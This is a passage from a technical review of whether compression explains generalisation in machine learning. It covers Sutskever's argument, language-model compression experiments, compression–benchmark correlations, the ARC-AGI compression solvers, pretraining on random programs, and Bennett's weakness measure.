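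Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, offered an explanation in a 2023 talk, transcribed with commentary in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He starts with training data that include the right answers, where a short counting proof like the one behind the Occam bound explains why a low training error carries over to new examples. A language model has no such guarantee, because it is trained to predict text and people then use it for a different objective.

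Sutskever imagines compressing two files. Let X be a large collection of text and Y the data for a task, such as a list of questions with their answers. If C(X) is the number of bits a compressor needs for X, a good compressor should satisfy

C(X, Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y),

because it can use patterns in one file to shorten the other. The difference between the two sides measures the structure that the files share. Suppose the text takes 1,000,000 bits on its own, the questions and answers take 5,000, and the two together take 1,002,000. If the compressor encodes the text first, the task data then add only 2,000 bits instead of 5,000. The text has therefore improved the predictions for the task.

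The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that outputs Y given access to X. No other compressor with the same access can beat this program by more than the length of that compressor's code. A learner that found the program would therefore have almost no regret, because no other learner could have got much more help from X. This does not guarantee success, since X may be noise. Sutskever also claims that compressing both files together works about as well as compressing Y with access to X, but he omits the proof.

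Sutskever assumes that the argument carries over from this ideal to neural networks. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the argument holds only if training resembles a search through short programs closely enough to find much of what X and Y share. He says the theory explains what networks do "if you squint hard enough". Many compressors would miss most of what X and Y share. For example, gzip looks back only 32 kilobytes, so it could use almost nothing from a long text to compress the task data that follow it.

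Limited computing time is another obstacle. If X lists products of two large primes and Y lists their prime factors, a joint compressor can save a lot of space by storing only the primes. But if factoring is hard, a fast learner that has studied X cannot predict Y.

Sutskever concedes that one can explain much of what language models do without this theory, since a model of internet text will continue the patterns in a document. He therefore looks for evidence in images. In 2020, OpenAI trained Transformers to predict the next pixel, then fitted a linear classifier to their internal activity. On CIFAR-10, models that predicted pixels better also gave better classifiers. On the larger ImageNet, the models came close to the best methods of the time that learned without labels. Sutskever adds that the theory does not explain why a linear classifier can extract the useful information so easily.

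### Text models that compress images and speech

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues measured how well models trained mainly on text compress images and audio as well as text. They used Google DeepMind's Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. They compared the models with gzip and two specialised lossless formats, PNG for images and FLAC for audio. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

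| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

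Not counting the size of the model itself, Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. The paper's abstract gives even better rates for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. Its result on Wikipedia is less surprising, because its training data included Wikipedia. The small Transformer trained on text more than doubled the size of the images and the speech, so training on text does not always produce a general compressor.

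Delétang and colleagues attribute the large models' success to in-context learning. The weights stay fixed, but the predictions adapt to the data the model has just processed, and compression did improve within each 2,048-byte sample. The models may therefore have learned general ways to detect repetition and gradual change, which would help them predict neighbouring pixels even if they had learned nothing about what the pictures show.

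### When the model's size counts

The last column of the table reverses the ranking. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed file together are 140 times as large as the original. Chinchilla saves 24 percentage points more than gzip on Wikipedia, so it would have to compress about 580 gigabytes of similar text to make up for the size of its weights. It would need around 20 terabytes to overtake the smaller Llama 2, which compresses almost as well.

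Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, point out that a receiver cannot decode the file without the trained network. Anyone who claims to have found a shorter description of some data must therefore count the network's size, as in any two-part code. The size need not count in a test of how well a finished model predicts data created after its training, because the model cannot have stored those data and the code length is its log loss on a fair test.

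Greene ran a test of this kind with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, using news articles published a year after the models' release. Gzip compressed the articles to 3.03 bits per byte, and the 14-billion-parameter model compressed them to 0.60. A model can therefore compress text well without having seen it before. The same model compressed James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which is written in idiosyncratic language, to 1.87 bits per byte. If the weights count towards the compressed size, even the smallest Qwen3 model would need to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of news to beat zstd, a newer program than gzip.

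A better test of whether learning itself is compression is to compare the size of the weights with that of the training data, which are far larger than a one-gigabyte test file. The generalisation bounds for language models use this comparison.

Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues looked for models small enough to outperform standard compressors even on a one-gigabyte file. They trained Transformers of at most 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, audio or mixtures of these, and tested them on data from other sources. With their size counted, the best models beat gzip, PNG and FLAC. They compressed audio to 49% of its original size, against 54% for FLAC. But the models did well only on kinds of data they had trained on, and adding other kinds to the training mixture did not help them compress the original kind. Small models evidently learned little structure shared by text, images and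 sound. This result is consistent with Sutskever's inequality, which guarantees no particular saving, but it shows that the saving depends heavily on the learner.

### Compression and benchmark scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public language models, with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, to find out whether better compressors are also better at tasks. They tested general models in three areas, using 12 benchmarks, and specialised models only in their own area. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of recent text, to reduce the risk that the models had trained on it. They measured compression in bits per character, because models divide text into tokens differently, and gave every model the same amount of context.

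| Area | Text to compress | Correlation between bits per character and average score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | −0.935 |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | −0.937 |
| Mathematics | Mathematical research papers | −0.953 |

The correlations are negative because models that need fewer bits score higher. Across all three areas combined, the correlation was −0.93, and a straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about three percentage points. About three million characters were enough for a stable result, so the measure takes little computation and evaluators can keep replacing the text with newer material.

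Part of the correlation could come from how the benchmarks are scored. In four of the 12, a model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, so scoring already involves comparing code lengths. But the correlation was just as strong for TriviaQA, where models write their own answers.

### Size, training data and leaked tests

Larger models trained on more data tend to compress better and score higher, so scale could produce the correlation even if compression contributed nothing. In the scores that Huang and colleagues published, ten models have six or seven billion parameters. Among these, the correlation between the bits needed to compress code and the coding score is −0.96, so parameter count cannot fully explain the relationship. Training data are still a likely shared cause, since the three models with the best coding scores among the ten specialise in code.

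Among the six models in the largest size group, the correlation for knowledge and common sense is only −0.31. These models have similar scores, which weakens any correlation, but a correlation this low also means that compression poorly predicts which of them scores highest.

Leaked benchmarks are another problem. Huang and colleagues found signs that three Qwen models had been trained on questions from two mathematics benchmarks, and excluded those models when calculating the correlation for mathematics. Including them weakens the correlation from −0.95 to −0.89. Excluding them was reasonable because the evidence of a leak did not come from their scores. The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored higher than their compression predicted, and Huang and colleagues suspected that special training data was the reason but could not check.

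The correlation also depends on how well the compressed text matches the task. Mathematics scores correlated at only −0.62 with compression of web pages, and knowledge scores at −0.83 with compression of Python code. When models solved mathematics problems by writing short programs, their scores correlated with compression at −0.73 for code alone, −0.79 for mathematical papers alone and −0.93 for the two combined. No single compression score measured general ability, and researchers had to decide which text resembled each task.

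*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) uses this dependence to choose training data. It selects text on which models' losses best reflect their abilities, on the hypothesis that training on such text also improves those abilities most. One-billion-parameter models trained on the selected text had an average accuracy 5.3 percentage points higher than those trained on randomly selected text. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than a comparison of finished models. However, it does not isolate the effect of compressing a given text better, because it also changes what a model learns about.

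Even with suitable text, models that compress almost equally well can differ in their benchmark scores. DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters compresses Python code to 0.316 bits per character and scores 32.0% on the coding benchmarks, while Falcon with 40 billion parameters compresses it to 0.320 bits and scores 20.7%.

### Lower loss without better reasoning

Public models differ in too many ways to show why such pairs diverge. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues trained their own models on the same 125 billion tokens. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. Adding experts without changing how many were active steadily reduced the loss on both training and held-out text.

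Scores on TriviaQA rose as training loss fell. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, rose at first but could then decline. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. Better compression of general text therefore did not guarantee better reasoning, and the amount of computation per token also mattered. When GSM8K scores declined, the models' log loss on the correct answers also got worse. This partly supports the compression view, because compression of the relevant text still reflected ability even though compression of the overall training mixture did not.

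In three studies, better prediction usually accompanied better performance on other tasks, but there were exceptions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for models trained on human chess games with a fixed computing budget, the model size that best predicted new games was close to the best size for solving chess puzzles. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that language models with 150 million parameters were more accurate overall when their loss was lower, but ranking them by loss and by accuracy gave different orders. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of models, with only weight decay varying within each group. Models with lower loss usually reasoned better after further training, but in three of the groups, some models had lower loss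 and worse reasoning than others.

Log loss can also favour a less accurate model, because it measures confidence as well as accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for perplexity, a standard score that ranks models in the same order as average log loss. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and is always 99.9% confident, while another answers 80% correctly and is always 80% confident. The first has an average log loss of 1.00 bits per question and the second 0.72, so the less accurate model is the better compressor.

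Averaging the loss over long texts also hides mistakes. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a Transformer of a common type can confidently copy arbitrarily long pieces of some sequence, it copies some other long strings wrongly with almost the same average loss. For example, a model may copy a long row of zeros correctly but miss a single 1 at the end, which makes the answer wrong but hardly affects the average.

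### After reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and receives a reward for good ones, so the training no longer aims at predicting what other people write. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained this way on human feedback tended to excel at complex tasks but had become worse at predicting ordinary text. Further training on text prediction did not fully restore the ability. The paper proposes that these models concentrate probability on particular phrases, which helps them plan a long answer but makes them poor at predicting other people's writing.

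A model can therefore become more capable while compressing text less well. Huang and colleagues excluded such models because these are no longer general-purpose compressors, so the correlation they found applies only to models before this stage. The weaker claim could still be true that the best compressors before reinforcement learning become the most capable models after it.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can fail. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one, and average log loss does not show how often that happens on the hardest questions. In this invented example, each question has one correct answer.

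| Model | Probability of the correct answer | Average log loss | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/32 on every question | 5 bits | 3% | nearly 100% |
| B | 1/2 on 90% of questions, about one in a million on the rest | 2.9 bits | 45% | 90% |

Model B compresses the answers better and does better with a single attempt, but model A is a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues measure this difference with a coverage profile, which is the share of responses to which the model assigns at most 1/N of the probability that the data source does. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for success when picking the best of about N attempts. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's predictions were still improving on average.

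They also prove that training on next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than log loss. So learning to compress may prepare a model for reinforcement learning, even though the compression score is not the best measure of how well prepared it is.

The available experiments only partly support the weaker claim. In the chess study, models trained longer on human games stayed ahead after training on worked solutions, before any reinforcement learning. Nakamura and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their mixture-of-experts models, but those with too many experts still reasoned worse, despite their lower loss.

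### Agent systems measured in bits

Many language models now work inside agent systems, which also include tools, search and automatic checks. Qin and Zhang propose measuring the whole system in bits. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the task description, and the receiver also has the system. The code length is the number of additional bits the receiver needs to produce an acceptable result. A component's value is the average number of bits that adding it saves.

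| Component added | What the system has to reproduce | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that reverses text | Wikipedia text written backwards | 2.88 per byte | 0.74 per byte |
| List of legal moves | Chess games | 9.83 per move | 6.55 per move |
| Similar protein as a template | Hidden parts of a protein | 200.7 per protein | 116.8 per protein |
| Relevant documents | Answers to questions | 24.5 per answer | 6.2 per answer |

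If many results would be acceptable, the sender does not have to encode a particular one. The system generates numbered attempts from shared random seeds, and the sender transmits the number of an attempt that passes the check. If none passes, the sender encodes one correct result in full.

The main advantage of measuring in bits rather than success rates is that it can show progress on tasks a system almost never completes. A component that raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ saves 90 bits but would make no visible difference to the success rate.

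This advantage does not always matter. In one experiment, feedback from an automatic check reduced the code length for a working protein from 403 bits to 28 and raised the success rate from 68% to 98%. Identifying a successful attempt by its number takes about six bits, while encoding a protein in full after a failure takes more than 1,000. Nearly all of the saving therefore comes from fewer failures, which the success rate already measures.

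The proposal also does not count the size of anything the receiver already has. A search tool that returns a page containing the answer gets full credit, much as the one-gigabyte decompressor would if nobody counted its size. The saved bits measure how useful a component is for a task, not how much the system has learned. They also depend on computing time. In a story-compression experiment, letting the sender try 64 summaries instead of one reduced the code from 292 bits to 128 without any change to the model. Qin and Zhang say such scores have to be reported with the computing budget and the standard for an acceptable result, and they present their small experiments as exploratory.

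### Why the correlation does not explain generalisation

A model's code length on new text measures generalisation, because it is the log loss on data outside the training set. Huang and colleagues therefore found a correlation between two kinds of success on new material, predicting text and completing tasks. The correlation fits Sutskever's idea that text and tasks share structure that a model can learn, but it does not show that either kind of success comes from a short description of the training data, because the code length does not count the weights.

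DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon compress Python code to almost the same number of bits per character, but a plain list of Falcon's weights would be about 30 times as long as a list of DeepSeek-Coder's. Either model could contain far less information than its weights take up, and its bits per character on new text do not measure how much information it contains. A model that had memorised its training data and one that had found a compact rule would get the same score if they predicted the new text equally well.

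## Tests of learners built to compress

Researchers can test whether compression causes generalisation by making a short description the goal of training and then checking how the learner does on new data. This lets them choose how strongly to favour compression instead of measuring it afterwards, although other parts of the design may still explain any success. Blier and Ollivier's variational networks, an early attempt, generalised worse than ordinary networks. Later attempts include a network that learns from a single puzzle, a search for short programs, and networks that learn from the output of random programs.

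### Compressing one puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "shrink the large object and give it the colour of the scattered dots". The solver has to produce the output for a new input. It has two guesses, and a guess counts only if the grid's size and every cell's colour are right. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver has only a handful of examples to generalise from. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 training puzzles and 400 harder evaluation puzzles. The average person can solve about 76% of the training puzzles.

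Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, built CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. It starts each puzzle from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone. The network turns an array of random numbers, z, into colour probabilities for every cell of every grid in the puzzle, including the missing answer grid.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the known grids to a receiver who already has the network. The sender transmits z, followed by the corrections needed to turn the network's probabilities into the actual colours. The total length is approximately

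KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + Σ log₂ 1/p(cell).

The first term is the number of bits for z. It measures how far the distribution of z, with means μ and variances Σ, differs from the standard noise N(0, I) that the receiver expects. The second term adds up the log loss over the cells of the known grids. Each training step adjusts μ, Σ and the network's weights to reduce the total. The total leaves out the missing answer, so the network can fill it with anything. Liao and Gu rely on Occam's razor, expecting the shortest description of the known grids to produce the correct answer.

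Because z is random, the answer grid varies from step to step. CompressARC keeps a tally of the answers during training, gives less weight to early and uncertain ones, and submits the two with the highest totals.

In one puzzle, light blue lines divide each grid into boxes, and the colour of a box depends on its direction from the centre. After 50 steps, the network had copied the lines into the answer. After 200 steps, it filled the spaces between them with blobs of colour, and after 350, most of the boxes had the right colours. By the end, only four of the 18 parts of z contained any information. They recorded the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions.

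Such a table is much shorter than a list of cells. Listing the cells of a 10-by-10 grid in four colours takes 200 bits, while assigning one of four colours to each of four directions takes eight. A network that can apply the table can use it in every example, including the one with the missing answer.

### Which puzzles CompressARC solves

CompressARC ran for 2,000 steps on each puzzle, which took about 20 minutes, and solved 34.75% of the training puzzles and 20% of the evaluation puzzles. The evaluation score rose from 1.25% after 100 steps to 19.25% after 1,000 and then levelled off. Allowing 1,000 guesses per puzzle instead of two would have raised the final evaluation score to 33.75%. For roughly one evaluation puzzle in seven, the network produced the right answer at some point but did not rank it in its top two.

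CompressARC can fill in missing parts of a pattern, crop a grid, join dots with lines and move shapes a short distance. It cannot count, rotate or rescale a shape, repeat an operation many times, or tell whether a shape is connected. When a puzzle required extending a pattern from the edge to the middle of the grid, it did so correctly for a short distance and guessed the rest.

Many of these failures involve rules that are short in an ordinary programming language, such as "rotate the shape", but that CompressARC has no layer to express compactly. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference among hypotheses amounts to a code, and CompressARC's code depends heavily on the layers that Liao and Gu designed.

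### What the architecture contributes

Swapping two colours, reordering the examples, or rotating or flipping all the grids changes CompressARC's calculations in the corresponding way, so the network starts with no preference for red over green or left over right. Some layers shift a grid by one cell or carry information along a row, column or diagonal. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to help design the layers, and believe particular layers provide particular abilities.

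The symmetries also partly compensate for the objective's failure to count the network's weights. Even at one bit each, the weights would take more than ten times as much space as a plain list of five 20-by-20 grids in ten colours, so a network with unconstrained weights could memorise the puzzle in them. But weights that treat all colours alike cannot record that "up" goes with red. That information has to come from z, and the objective counts every bit of z.

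This protection is incomplete. In a puzzle about drawing a box around a shape, the information in one part of z dropped sharply between steps 600 and 1,000, but the answer did not change. Liao and Gu believe the weights had memorised that information, and they call their decision not to compress the weights "somewhat reckless". They also penalised errors in the known grids more heavily than bits in z, so the loss is not an exact code length even for the parts it counts.

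Liao and Gu compared CompressARC with a U-Net, a standard image network, which trained only on the examples in each puzzle and solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. The U-Net had a different architecture as well as a different objective, and it scored zero whenever the input and output grids differed in size. Training it on randomly transformed grids, to teach it symmetries, lowered its score on the training puzzles from 2.5% to 1%. The comparison shows that CompressARC's combination of objective and architecture works, but not how much each contributes. Training the same network with and without the term for z could measure the effect of compression alone.

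Some methods solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without explicitly penalising description length. Liao and Gu cite a brute-force search through rules that solved 40% of a separate set of the puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small Transformer from scratch by next-token prediction on the whole collection of puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The model solved 44% of the evaluation puzzles. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, whereas CompressARC needed 138 hours for the evaluation set on a different card. Vakde's model could learn concepts that several puzzles share, while CompressARC starts each puzzle with only what its designers built in.

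### Counting the weights as well

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) study objectives that do count a network's weights. The length of a plain list of weights is a poor measure of complexity because it depends on the network's size even when the network computes something simple. Shaw and colleagues wanted a code in which a Transformer's description is about as long as the shortest program for the function it computes.

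They prove that such codes exist for families of ever larger Transformers. In the proof, fixed weights make the Transformer act as an interpreter for a universal computer, and extra tokens at the start of the input contain the program. The interpreter takes a constant number of bits to describe, and the program takes as many bits as its length. Larger Transformers can run longer programs for more steps. In the limit, the shortest total description of any dataset is at most a constant longer than under any other two-part code.

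Shaw and colleagues also designed a version that ordinary training methods can try to minimise. It treats each weight as a probability distribution and compares that distribution with a prior shared by a group of weights. The prior is made of several overlapping bell curves. Weights that cluster around a few values take few bits to describe, and a weight whose value doesn't matter can keep the prior's distribution, which takes no bits. Training adjusts the prior along with the weights, and the theoretical guarantee still holds.

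To test this objective, they trained Transformers to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones, then tested the networks on longer strings. In one run, training started from weights they had compiled from a short program. All the networks labelled the training strings perfectly.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
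|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Constructed | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The constructed solution generalises perfectly, and its description is more than 3,000 times shorter than that of the solution training found from random weights. It therefore scores far better on the objective, but the optimiser never reached it. The optimiser also missed the short solution when a much smaller network was trained on a simple identity task. In that case the prior collapsed into a single bell curve, but the short solution needed several narrow ones.

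A learner built to compress may therefore generalise badly because it failed to compress. This could also explain why Blier and Ollivier's variational networks did worse than ordinary ones, but nobody has constructed a short solution for their photographs to allow the same check. Parity is also an especially favourable case for the objective, because the researchers already knew the rule and knew that it had a short program. The experiment shows only that one very short description generalises.

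### Searching for short programs

A program's length is easier to measure than a neural network's description length. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a puzzle solver that uses programs instead of a neural network. It looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, counting both the programs' errors and their complexity. An evolutionary search proposes the programs, guided by pattern-matchers based on concepts that nearly all humans share. AlexNot keeps a range of possible answers with approximate probabilities, and people can read every step of its reasoning.

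Case and Danger tested AlexNot on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI benchmark from 2025. Its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Each puzzle cost $0.000035, less than one five-thousandth of the $0.20 that ARC Prize, which runs the competition, lists for the winning systems of 2025. A variant of AlexNot also recovered known differential equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements.

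One section of the paper is titled "Compression Is Not All You Need". Compression covers only one of the three principles in the paper's title, understanding, which here means judging how well a program explains the examples. It doesn't provide a way to find that program. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, so a solver with limited time also needs a good search method and some idea of where to look. Case and Danger stress efficiency for this reason, noting that brute force could solve any task given unlimited resources. They add two further preferences for simplicity, which they associate with language and perception.

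AlexNot's pattern-matchers and CompressARC's specially designed layers both give the learner knowledge about puzzles before it sees any examples, so neither system isolates the effect of a preference for short descriptions.

Systems built on large pretrained models now score far higher. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in the 2026 competition scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another high-scoring system, in which several copies of an open-source language model with 176 billion parameters write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step examines and revises their answers. The table gives ARC-AGI-2 scores, though the systems were not all tested on the same puzzles.

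| System | Set of puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public evaluation | 13.33% |
| NVARC, the 2025 winner | Private evaluation | 24.0% |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Competition leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Frieder's coding agents | Public leaderboard | 87.22% |
| Chen's system, the 2026 winner | Private evaluation | 91.25% |

The score for the combination suggests that AlexNot solves some puzzles that NVARC, a neural system, does not. Frieder's agents also solve puzzles by writing and testing programs, but they use a pretrained language model instead of the evolutionary search. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, so the result isn't clear evidence for or against compression.

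Pretrained models can also produce short descriptions when brevity is not their explicit goal. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules the player must discover. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes an ARC Prize analysis in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a compact symbolic model of each game and used it to choose moves. It scored 63%, or 99% with an adapter. According to Faisal, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with such an adapter. Compact descriptions are evidently useful for playing these games, but the scores do not show whether a preference for brevity helped the model discover the rules.

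### Learning from random programs

CompressARC and AlexNot begin a new search for every puzzle. A network could instead do most of this work in advance by learning to predict the output of many different programs. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks this way to imitate Solomonoff induction. They repeatedly generated a random program, ran it for a limited time, and trained a network to predict each symbol of its output from the symbols before it.

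The network is never given the programs, but to minimise its log loss it has to predict as if it were averaging over them. For example, if three-quarters of the programs whose output begins 0101 print a 0 next, the best forecast after 0101 is a 75% chance of a 0. If short programs come up more often, they count for more in this average. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that, as the limits on program length, running time and output rise and the number of samples grows, the best possible forecasts approach a normalised version of Solomonoff's mixture. A trained network will match these forecasts only if it can represent them and training finds the right weights, assumptions that Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

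Many random programs produce nothing of interest, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also changed how they sampled programs, which increased the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They prove that the resulting mixture is still universal if a program can compute the sampling probabilities, every program has a positive probability, and these probabilities shrink to zero as programs get longer. The result resembles the theorem Sterkenburg uses to argue that M does not depend on a special preference for short programs.

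No one can compute the ideal forecasts for unrestricted programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on simpler sources, where the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones and an exact solution exists. The large Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time) predicted new sequences of 256 symbols as well as the optimal method. The LSTMs still predicted well on sequences of 1,024 symbols. Networks can therefore learn to average over a large set of hypotheses, at least when new sequences come from the same kind of source.

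Large Transformers trained on random programs also did well on other tasks, which Grau-Moya and colleagues take as a sign that the models learned reusable patterns. But the theorem in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* implies that good average performance does not show that the models came close to Solomonoff's mixture in every environment.

### Choosing which programs to learn from

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to choose the programs instead of setting the sampling probabilities by hand. Both networks started with random weights. In each round, the second network (the "generator") wrote programs in a minimal language, and the first (the "learner") trained to predict their output. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the generator to write more of the programs that were useful to the learner.

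Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. But a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by inserting random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Schmidhuber avoids the same problem by rewarding his curious agent for progress in compression instead of surprise. The reward they settled on is

r = |g · Pd|,

where g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the program's output, d is the difference between the learner's current weights and its weights halfway through training so far, and P scales each weight by the optimiser's step size. If the learner already predicts the output well, g is close to zero. If the output is noise, g should be unrelated to the direction in which the learner has been improving. The reward is high for output that the learner cannot yet predict but that builds on what it has been learning.

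The generator is still somewhat biased towards short programs. It starts close to a fixed distribution in which each extra instruction makes a program 19 times less likely, and it is penalised for moving away from that distribution. For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on programs from a fixed distribution of this kind.

Both learners trained without natural data and then had to predict text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. As computing power increased, the loss on these data fell steadily with self-play and much more slowly with the fixed distribution. Self-play produced a program for the powers of three by round 256 and one for the Fibonacci numbers by round 512. None of the 164 million programs from the fixed distribution generated either kind of sequence, and Cowsik and colleagues estimate that either would take more than 53,000 rounds to appear there.

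The learner trained by self-play could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input. It reversed strings and looked up associated items with almost perfect accuracy. When adding numbers, it first predicted common bytes, then copied earlier ones. After about four examples it got the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight it got the first four right too. The learner trained on the fixed distribution showed little sign of this ability.

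Cowsik and colleagues tested whether the generator had improved by training new one-million-parameter learners on programs from different stages of self-play. Programs from later stages had higher estimated epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, and learners trained on them were better at predicting natural text, images and audio. Both methods favour short programs, so the advantage of self-play comes from choosing among them according to what the learner can learn next.

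Self-play led to much better results on images, music and speech than training on text from randomly generated grammars. The grammars, which provide a bias designed for language, still led to better results on natural text and code than the more general bias from self-play.

These results are strong evidence that the output of artificial programs shares useful structure with natural data, because neither network could have copied that structure from natural examples. Natural data still had some influence on training, since Cowsik and colleagues used the loss on web text and DNA to choose some training settings. They also chose the reward after trying several alternatives, and all their models had fewer than 25 million parameters. Self-play cannot teach a model facts about the world, such as the name of a city. It is also unclear which programs caused the transfer. Cowsik and colleagues suggest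 testing this by removing particular kinds of sequences from the training data and measuring how much worse the learner predicts natural data.

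## The claim that the least restrictive hypothesis generalises best

CompressARC, AlexNot and the networks trained on random programs all favour hypotheses that are short in some language. Michael Timothy Bennett argues that shortness itself contributes nothing to generalisation. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he offers proofs that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best generalisation. He recommends the weakest hypothesis that fits the observations, meaning the one that leaves the most possibilities open.

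A short hypothesis can be restrictive. "The shop never opens" is shorter than "The shop is closed on Sundays and public holidays", but it rules out far more. Bennett regards length as a property of a hypothesis's form and generalisation as a property of what it does. The same behaviour can have a short description for one interpreter, such as a computer or a body, and a long one for another. Bennett takes Leike and Hutter's work on rigged universal machines as a reason to look for a measure that does not depend on form. His rule in *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025) is that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary".

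### Statements and their completions

Bennett starts with a set of states, each of which is one way the world can be. A "program" in his sense is a set of states, and it is true in the states it contains. For example, "the light is on" is the set of all states in which the light is on. A vocabulary is the set of programs that a particular interpreter can distinguish. A statement is a selection of programs from the vocabulary that can all be true together. A completion of a statement keeps everything in it and may add more. The statement's extension is the set of all its completions, and its weakness is their number. If v is the vocabulary and L the set of statements, then

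L = {l ⊆ v : ⋂l ≠ ∅}, E_l = {y ∈ L : l ⊆ y}, weakness(l) = |E_l|.

*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) gives an example with two programs, a = {1, 2, 4} and b = {1, 3, 4}. Both are true in states 1 and 4, so they can form a statement together. A statement's length is the number of programs in it.

| Statement | Extension | Length | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| { } | { }, {a}, {b}, {a, b} | 0 | 4 |
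| {a} | {a}, {a, b} | 1 | 2 |
| {b} | {b}, {a, b} | 1 | 2 |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | 2 | 1 |

The 2024 paper leaves out the empty statement, while *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026) includes it. The 2026 paper also renames weakness "freedom" because people disliked the old name.

In this table the shorter statement is always the weaker one, but rankings by length and by weakness can differ if some programs exclude others. Suppose the vocabulary also contains d = {1, 2} and p = {5}. No other program is true in state 5, so {p} has only itself as a completion and a weakness of 1. The longer statement {a, b} has two completions, itself and {a, b, d}, so its weakness is 2.

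A task consists of a set of inputs, I, and a set of correct outputs, O. Inputs are statements, and the available outputs are their completions. A policy, Bennett's later term for a hypothesis, is a statement that restricts the choice of output. It is correct if

E_I ∩ E_π = O,

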